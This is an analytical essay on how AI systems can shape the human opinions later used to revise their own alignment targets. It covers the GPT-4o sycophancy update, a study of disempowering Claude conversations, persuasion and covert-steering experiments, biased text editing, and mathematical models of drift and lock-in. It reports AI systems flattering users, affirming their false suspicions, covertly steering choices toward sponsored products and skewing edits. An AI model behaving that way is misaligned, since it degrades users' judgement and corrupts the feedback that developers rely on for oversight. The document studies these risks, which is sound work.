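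In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the episode to the combined effect of several changes, including the use of thumbs-up data and changes to how the model used memory and more recent information. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

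User approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. If training has already taught a model to please people, asking people whether they like it is a poor independent check.

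In this episode, the model was still far from capturing the revision process. It had not persuaded its users or its developer that flattery was good. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release, and within two days it had concluded that something was wrong.

As part of its response, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent. It would not help someone like Alice, who ended up eating badly but was satisfied.

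### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

The GPT-4o episode does not show whether real people reward worse things than flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Claude models classified the conversations, which let the researchers study them without reading them. Over 95% of the main classifier's judgements were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

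The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a single conversation rarely shows whether the harm took place. They separately counted conversations with signs of actual harm, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. The rates for moderate cases come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.

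| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Moderate potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 5,600 |

Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

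When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already suspected, for example that people were conspiring against them, rather than by pushing a view of its own. With value judgements, users nearly always asked for a verdict on questions such as whether they or their partner had behaved badly, and Claude gave one instead of helping them work out what they thought.

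Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings were well below average for value judgements and actions, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so a developer who relied on ratings would count those conversations as successes.

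This suggests a possible feedback loop in which people reward replies that weaken their judgement, training makes such replies more common, and ratings that reflect this weaker judgement guide the next round of training. The study supports the first step, but people who leave ratings may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

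The evidence for the next step is weaker. The researchers tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, but it offered little protection against such replies either. The prompts were artificial and the model that classified the replies was sometimes inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

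Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't identify the cause, so the increase doesn't show that training on ratings is responsible. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which also counts against the simple explanation that each round of training makes the problem worse.

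The study provides the least evidence about lasting changes in people's values. It examined each conversation separately, and it could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user said something about it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would have no reason to complain. To find such changes, researchers would have to measure the same people's values repeatedly and compare them with a no-AI baseline.

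## How far do AI systems shift people's opinions and values?

An AI system trying to change someone's mind about a policy can shift their opinion by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation, more than expert human persuaders do. When a chatbot tried to do this covertly over eight weeks of ordinary use, it had almost no effect.

These findings come from experiments that randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or a comparison group, which provides the baseline that the ratings data lack. Nearly all of them measure opinions about policies or beliefs about facts, and very few measure values.

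### One conversation with an AI that argues a case

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

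The humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. To help them perform well, the researchers let them choose the proposals, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
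| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI's length and speed made more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It was still as persuasive as the best humans in the study, and the limit reduced its influence by less than a third.

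Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

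In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Asking it to be brief cut the number of claims it made by about a third without detectably weakening its effect, which fits this account less well. Perhaps extra claims matter less after a certain number, or matter less for conspiracy theories than for policies.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

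Other experiments find roughly similar effects, which vary in size by issue. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 19,145 participants, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

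Most of the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so the AI's did not fade faster. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) likewise found that one conversation with an AI changed partisans' attitudes only in the short term.

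### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes discussing a policy with someone who was arguing for it, but most people who open a chatbot want help with something like an email or a recipe. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested the effect of persuasion that has to fit into that kind of use.

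Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

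Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. The result is good evidence for that, but it is less informative about why the covert chatbot was so weak, because secrecy wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The open chatbot discussed the policy throughout, while the covert one had to wait for the user to bring it up. A covert chatbot might do better on a subject that people raise every day, such as their health or relationships.

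Others had already suspected that AI might be less persuasive in the world than in the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. Eight days before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency could now use this technology, but there was no sign of it working. This lack of visible success is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to trace, but it supports the same conclusion.

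### What the contrast means for a vote on an AI system's principles

In the hypothetical panel of 100 users, 45 members would have backed the amendment without the assistant and 55 would have opposed it. Kalla's chatbots argued against whatever view a person already held, so the figures apply most naturally to the 55 opponents. If the supporters keep their view, an effect of 1 percentage point would win over about half a person, and the amendment would still fail. An effect of 21 points would win over about 12 people, and the amendment would pass with 57 votes.

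These figures concern one economic policy, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a question about how AI systems should behave. But they suggest that a developer should worry more about what the assistant does in the week of the vote than about what it did earlier in the year.

Kalla's reason for discounting the survey experiments also doesn't apply to a panel that a developer asks to consider an amendment, because the developer has made sure that the topic comes up. Members who want to understand the amendment may well ask an AI assistant about it, and most of them probably will if the developer supplies one for the purpose. They would then resemble the people who had one open conversation much more than those who used a covert persuader for eight weeks.

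A panel that votes straight after talking to an AI votes when the AI's effect on members' opinions is largest. If the developer waited several months before holding the vote, most of that effect would probably be gone, but members might also have forgotten anything useful they had learned. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, and a delay weakens the effects of both.

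Human advocates also influence panels, and the table shows that good ones are nearly as persuasive as AI systems. But a panel usually hears from several people who disagree, so their effects partly cancel. If every member consults the same model and it leans slightly to one side, the errors all point in the same direction. Discussion among the members might correct this or spread it further.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

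The persuasive chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A developer would presumably not give the panel's assistant such instructions, and might hope that leaving them out would solve the problem.

Removing an AI's aim to persuade reduces its influence less than one would expect. In one version of *Just the Facts*, the AI had no persuasive aim and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade them. The effect was much weaker when the AI was told to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations and also found that a model could shift opinions without being explicitly instructed to.

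Much of this influence may be welcome, as when someone stops believing a conspiracy theory because an AI has shown them the evidence. But the same result means that an assistant that only answers questions can shift a panel's views through its choice of facts, and that an auditor who looks only for persuasive instructions will miss this influence.

Warning people may not be enough either. *Just the Facts* found no detectable reduction in persuasion when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did find a reduction when participants first saw a card showing the chatbot's exact instructions. The fuller disclosure may explain the difference, or people may be warier about policy than about conspiracy theories. Warnings about intent also don't apply to an assistant that influences people without intending to.

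A chatbot's political slant can also depend on who is asking. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of them switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The analysis is preliminary and measures what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. An effect like this would tend to strengthen panel members' existing views, without necessarily moving the average.

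### Selecting what people see and editing what they write

A system's recommendations can strongly affect what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot steered people towards the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with the roughly 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference, and only 17.9% detected the steering.

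Most people care much less about which free book they get than about their political or moral views, so the figure is weak evidence of how far recommendations can shift opinions. It is more useful for judging whether a developer could detect influence by asking users, since most users of such a system would say it had not influenced them.

AI writing assistance can also shift people's opinions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports experiments in which people wrote about an issue while an AI offered biased suggestions for finishing their sentences. Participants' attitudes shifted, including among people who had not accepted the suggestions. In one experiment, with 1,097 participants, the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure each person's change directly.

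In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models edit social media posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. They used classifiers to place each text on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models consistently shifted posts in particular directions, even though the main analysis excluded any edit that switched sides. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic in the main test except atheism.

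A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). When asked directly, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism, but their edits still shifted posts against it. A developer who checks for bias by asking a model for its opinions could therefore miss the bias in its editing.

The researchers then used a mathematical model to work out how far such edits could spread. Each person in a network has an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, their new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions that they see others express. The weight on their starting opinion, λ, measures how stubborn they are. An AI edits every message before anyone sees it, and in the simplest version it turns an opinion x into

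mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and a smaller m means heavier editing. The AI then acts like an extra neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes their mind.

The special case where everybody starts with the same opinion x₀ and is equally stubborn is easy to solve. Opinions stop changing when x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν). Compared with x₀, the final opinion has then shifted by

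(1 − λ)(1 − m)(ν − x₀) / (1 − (1 − λ)m)

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.9 and m is 0.95. A single edit changes a message from 0.5 to 0.52, which few people would notice. If people put 20% of the weight on their own starting opinion, the network ends up at about 0.57, a shift more than three times as large as that of the single edit. If they put 50% on it, the network ends up at about 0.52, with no amplification.

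The strength of the effect depends heavily on how much people defer to one another. In simulations on real network data, Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that the shift in average opinion could be much larger than the original bias. However, they did not observe actual people changing their minds, and the model assumes that people keep averaging their opinions in the same way and never learn to discount AI-polished text.

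The editing matters to a revision process even if it persuades no one. Suppose ten thousand users comment on the amendment, and many of them use the assistant to tidy up their writing. If the assistant makes each comment it edits slightly more favourable, the developer will see more support than the users feel.

Bias can also come from the instructions a company gives a chatbot, rather than from training. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X that asks the chatbot Grok to explain a post. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to a single guideline in X's instructions. Such a bias is easier to correct than one in the model itself, provided that someone outside the company can see the instructions.

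### How often people change their minds anyway

People give different answers to the same moral question at different times even when nobody is trying to influence them. A developer who compares two surveys can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the AI.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how large the variation is. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children they had, how long they had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 of these choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

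Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, responses to the repeated cases changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. People changed their answers more often when a case involved several trade-offs than when nearly every feature favoured one patient. Amendments to an AI system's principles are likely to resemble the harder cases, because easy ones don't need a vote.

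Suppose that each member of the 100-person panel has a 10% chance of randomly switching sides between two votes. If 45 were in favour at first, the second vote would average 46, but a result of 42 or 50 would not be surprising. The 15 votes that the assistant accounts for in the original example would be easy to distinguish from this random switching, but a one-vote shift, as in Kalla's covert condition, would not.

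Large experiments can detect small effects despite random variation. Kalla could measure a very small effect because both groups fluctuate in the same way, and with thousands of participants the fluctuations mostly cancel out. Random variation is a serious problem for a developer who has already released an assistant to everyone, because there is no comparison group and a panel of 100 is too small for the fluctuations to cancel out. It also prevents anyone from attributing a particular member's changed vote to the assistant.

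Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants also seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and rely on fewer features of the patients, while others varied with no clear pattern. A panel that answers similar questions every year might drift in the same way without any AI involvement. To a developer who had only the results from before and after, this drift would look like AI influence. Keswani and colleagues add that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of people's choices doesn't show which of these caused a change.

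### Opinions and values

A person's opinion of a policy depends on their values and on what they think the policy will do. Someone who cares about low-paid workers might support a higher minimum wage, then oppose it after an AI convinces them that it would put those workers out of work. Their values haven't changed, so they can support it again if they later learn that the AI was wrong.

The persuasion experiments usually can't distinguish this kind of change from a change in values, but how the AI persuades is a clue. If it works mainly by supplying facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues and *Just the Facts* both suggest, much of the change is probably in belief. Evidence may be less likely to sway someone who disputes no facts but cares more about loyalty than about fairness. That is only an inference, since the studies tested conspiracy theories and policies, where one would expect facts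 to matter.

There is little direct evidence about how AI systems affect moral views. Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026), a blog post, describes a study in which Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people rate a set of moral scenarios, then discuss four of them with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot changed people's judgements, and the changes had grown two weeks later, whereas changes in opinions about policy shrink over time. But the sample was very small, and Keswani and colleagues found that moral judgements vary considerably within two weeks anyway. The comparison with the neutral chatbot partly controls for this, but researchers would need to replicate the result in a larger study before anyone relied on it.

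Even this study measured judgements about particular scenarios. Someone can revise their verdict on one case without changing the principles they apply to all the others. To show that an AI had changed a person's values, researchers would need to find the same lasting shift across many cases that the AI had never discussed.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a median of ten months, compared with one and two months in earlier studies of persuasive chatbots. The follow-up covered ten British policies and a single sitting with an AI, so it can't show whether people who use an assistant every day for years come to value different things through habit rather than argument.

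## What happens when influence and revision repeat?

The persuasion experiments measure one round of influence at most. A developer who revises a system's target every year runs many rounds, each starting from the opinions left by the previous one. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly measured AI's influence on people and left out how people's changed opinions reshape the AI. Evidence about the full loop comes mainly from mathematical models and simulations.

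*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model trained with RLHF doesn't automatically update after release as its users change. One cycle of influence and revision therefore lasts from one round of collecting opinions to the next.

### A small model of drift

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let h be the percentage of people who support some principle. The system leans b points beyond current opinion, so if 40% support the principle and b is 10, it behaves as though 50% did. During each cycle, people move a fraction k of the way towards the system's position. The developer then resets the target to their new opinion:

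new h = h + kb

With b = 10 and k = 0.1, support rises by one point per cycle, about as much as Kalla's covert chatbot achieved. If support starts at 40%, the principle has majority support after 11 cycles.

The drift continues because the developer keeps updating the target. If the developer had left the system at 50, people would have moved towards 50 and stopped there. Instead, each new version leans 10 points beyond the updated target, so people keep moving. This requires successive versions to lean the same way, as they might if they shared a bias in how they edit text. If the direction varied at random, much of the drift would cancel out.

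People also form opinions from sources that the system hasn't influenced, such as their own experience. Suppose these sources alone would lead them to an independent view h\*, and that people move a fraction λ of the way towards it each cycle:

new h = h + kb + λ(h\* − h)

Opinion stops moving at h\* + kb/λ, where the two forces balance. The table shows how far support has moved from a starting point of h\*.

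| Cycles | No pull | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Long run | rises until it reaches 100% | 20 | 5 |

A small effect can accumulate into a large one, but independent sources of opinion limit how large. The first cycle looks the same in all three columns, so a developer who accurately measured only the system's short-term effect couldn't tell which column applies. The developer would also need to know how strongly people return to views they formed elsewhere. Persuasion effects fade within months, which suggests that people do return to those views to some degree.

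The pull works only if its source stays independent of the assistant. If a user's friends and newspapers rely on the same assistant, h\* drifts too, and the limit moves with it.

### When new evidence stops mattering

In the drift model, λ never changes. Qiu and colleagues describe how the influence of independent evidence could shrink towards nothing because people and an AI system grow more confident by repeating each other's opinions.

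In the model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking noisy but unbiased measurements. The AI combines the people's beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own measurements. Each belief comes with a stated confidence, which the other side multiplies by a trust level. A trust level of 1 means accepting the stated confidence in full, and 0.2 means counting it at a fifth.

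Suppose there are 100 people and both trust levels are 0.2. If each person holds one unit of confidence, the AI receives 100 × 0.2 = 20 units. Each person then accepts 20 × 0.2 = 4 units from the AI, without realising that this partly repeats what they and everyone else already said. The 4 units become 16 after a second trip around the loop and 64 after a third. Real measurements add only one unit of confidence per step, so the early beliefs soon outweigh anything people learn later.

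Confidence grows in this way whenever

number of people × AI's trust in each person × people's trust in the AI > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold, the group settles on a false value with probability 1. At or below it, the group converges on the truth. They checked this with 15 numerical runs at each of three settings. When the product was 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth, and when it was 1.1, every run converged on a false value. The result also holds if trust varies between people and changes slowly, as long as the combined product stays above 1 by a fixed margin.

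"False" here means only that the group's final error isn't exactly zero. The proof shows that this is almost always the case, but it doesn't show that the error is large. If individual measurements are typically off by 10 points, the average of a single round from 100 people is typically off by about 1. A group that stopped learning at that point would be wrong by the theorem's standard but close enough for most purposes. The model leaves out a more worrying case, in which nearly everyone begins with the same mistake. Averaging wouldn't remove the mistake, and the group would be too confident to learn from later evidence. The ancient Greeks' admiration for death in battle might have survived this way.

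Qiu and colleagues call the threshold relatively weak, since with 100 people both trust levels need only exceed 0.1. But they add in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the AI likewise gave each of 100 people a trust level of 1/100, the product would equal people's trust in the AI, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. That is a much stronger condition, though some users may meet it on some subjects. Fact-checking, and any knowledge the AI gets from sources other than people, would also make lock-in less likely.

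### Simulated groups and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see the group's opinions, and then updated their own. On every topic, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

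The instructions may have produced part of this result. The simulated people had to take an "unambiguous stance" and could not call the topic complex, which discourages middle positions. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, so it passed on a single view rather than the range.

The model's leanings could explain more of the result. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that the final beliefs of connected language models depend surprisingly little on their initial beliefs. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) warns that such a population may move to one side because of persuasion or because the underlying model already favoured that side. Qiu and colleagues got extreme outcomes from several starting distributions and treat this as a sign of robustness, but one would also expect this if the model's leanings caused those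 outcomes. Simulated people may also be unusually easy to sway. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), their average susceptibility to others' opinions was above 80%.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year, and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion.

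If the loop narrows people's thinking, this variety should fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also looked for a sudden change of slope when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a change of slope on exactly that date suggests the switch caused it. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures they tried pointed to a loss of variety after switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

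Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else could have changed at the same time. Even if the new versions caused the drops, they differed from the old ones in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data, so the feedback loop may not be the reason. The measure tracks what people talk about rather than what they think, so two users arguing opposite sides on abortion count as raising the same concept. The data are therefore compatible with lock-in but don't show that anyone's opinions converged. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

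### Narrowing without persuasion

Repeated selection can narrow what a system produces even if nobody's opinion changes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a model that keeps training on its own outputs after two parties have filtered them:

1. The owner, meaning the company that develops the model, selects from its outputs.
2. The company trains the next version on that selection.
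3. The public uses the new version and keeps some of its outputs by sharing or upvoting them.
4. Those outputs join the data for the next round.

Both parties select outputs using the Bradley–Terry rule, which developers also use to learn from human comparisons in RLHF. An output that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to win a direct comparison as to lose it. If a party chooses from a large pool, the better output's share grows by the same factor relative to the other's. After ten selections, a one-point advantage has multiplied the better output's relative share by about 22,000. Outputs that everyone likes almost as much as the best ones therefore disappear.

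What remains in the long run depends on which outputs each party scores highest:

- If both have the same favourites, only those survive, and variety disappears fastest.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's survive, and the public's preferences decide only which of those remain.

The last outcome resembles a vote in which the developer chooses the amendments, so a panel can pick the least bad option but can't adopt one the developer left out.

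The owner's advantage may depend on details of the model, such as its assumption that each new version matches the owner's selection exactly. If both parties instead chose from large pools and their selections fully carried over to the next round, the order in which they chose wouldn't matter. The output with the highest combined score would win, even if it was neither party's favourite. In an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, the owner preferred shorter sentences than the public did, and the length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is hard to tell whether the owner won or the two sides compromised.

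Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two parties have different favourites, no repeated selection process of this kind can do all of the following:

- keep some of the outputs that only the owner likes best and some that only the public likes best;
- give both parties equal influence;
- reach the same result from any starting point.

They conclude that designers must choose which of these to give up. In the process they analyse, however, designers have less choice, because the other theorems imply that at least one party's distinctive favourites disappear whenever the two sides differ. Giving up equal influence or accepting dependence on the starting point wouldn't prevent this. Keeping both parties' favourites would require a different process, such as one that reserves space for minority views.

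The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry selection, perfect training and only two parties with fixed preferences. The long-run analysis also assumes that filtered outputs eventually far outnumber the original data. Because preferences are fixed, the model does not cover influence on people, which Falahati and colleagues list as future work.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study that case with a single group of users. In each round, users select from a model's outputs, the next version trains on the selection, and users' preferences shift slightly towards what the new version typically produces. If the model trains only on these selections, one output comes to dominate and users come to prefer it. Almost any output can become dominant if it starts with a large enough lead.

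In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users initially preferred them, and cats became dominant when the users initially preferred cats. But when real photographs, spread evenly over ten categories, made up 90% of the training data, the mix stayed close to even in both cases.

In these runs, the simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, or at most about 18% over the whole experiment. The collapse therefore came mostly from repeated selection, and users largely got what they had wanted from the start. The experiment is better evidence about shrinking variety than about changing preferences.

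The photographs play the same role as h\* in the drift model. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough such reference data, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. Their formula assumes the worst case, as they acknowledge, and is too conservative to show how much reference data is needed in practice. At the strength of preference in their main experiments, it guarantees a single outcome only if user-selected images make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, whereas 10% seemed safe in practice.

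If where a system ends up doesn't depend on where it started, the reference data largely determine the outcome, and whoever chooses those data gains much of the influence that the feedback loop loses. Giving users' choices more weight isn't a reliable alternative. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) found that when several models learn from one another's outputs, stronger selection by people doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to their preferences.

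### Why a stable result can be a bad one

A loop that has settled can mislead a developer, as Bob's matching surveys did. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) makes the point more general by studying predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. If this process settles, it reaches what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best possible one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining no longer changes it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data such a predictor induces cannot refute its optimality. But another model might have produced different data and performed better on that data.

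*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how bad a stable point can be. In a version of its example with specific numbers, a model has one adjustable setting, θ. Using the model produces data with the value z = 0.75θ, and the model's loss, which should be as low as possible, is ½θ² − θz.

Suppose θ starts at 1. The data then have the value 0.75, and the loss is −0.25. A setting of 0.75 would have given a loss of −0.28 on those data, so the developer switches to it. But the switch changes the data to about 0.56, and the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14. In every further round, the change again looks like an improvement on the latest data but makes the actual result worse. θ and the loss both approach 0, which is the worst loss any setting can produce.

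This example is extreme. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, stable points lie close to the best ones if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. They also give conditions under which retraining reliably settles. Miller and colleagues' example meets these second conditions, so settling doesn't show that the result is good.

Miller and colleagues recommend that developers anticipate a model's effect on the data instead of only retraining after each change. This makes sense for a bank, but it can be dangerous when the data are people's opinions, as Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining on the results gives a forecast of 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where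 the forecast matches the true chance and stops changing.

But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though the true chance is only 77% when that forecast is made. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the coin more predictable. A system that anticipated its effect on people in the same way would be rewarded for making them easier to predict or satisfy, like the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues studied.

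In these examples, the data change but the standard of success stays the same, since the bank always wants accurate forecasts. Großmann's performative target shift is a harder problem because the standard changes too. Großmann suggests that widespread interaction with AI systems might gradually make people more accepting of AI systems acting on their own initiative. If a developer then judged the systems by these new norms, the systems would look better aligned than before, even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

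A developer with a fixed standard can compare a stable point with the alternatives. In the drift model with λ = 0.05, opinion eventually settles 20 points from h\*, and every later survey confirms the target. The developer can't say whether this is worse than settling at h\* without first choosing which of people's views to judge by, as in Bob's case.

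## Does public deliberation break the circle if AI systems take part in it?

Public deliberation can reduce AI systems' influence over the revision of their own alignment targets, because participants hear facts and objections that the systems didn't choose. It doesn't remove that influence if AI systems also brief the participants, run the discussion or write up the result. In one experiment, conversations with chatbots moved opinions in broadly the same direction as earlier human deliberation. In another, AI facilitators changed how groups divided real money without significantly increasing agreement. A model can also affect the outcome after the vote, because developers use models to apply the agreed text in training.

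### Why deliberation might improve on ratings

A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one reply. That person may have thought about the reply for only a few seconds, without considering how the same behaviour would affect other users.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had more time and information. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then poll the citizens again.

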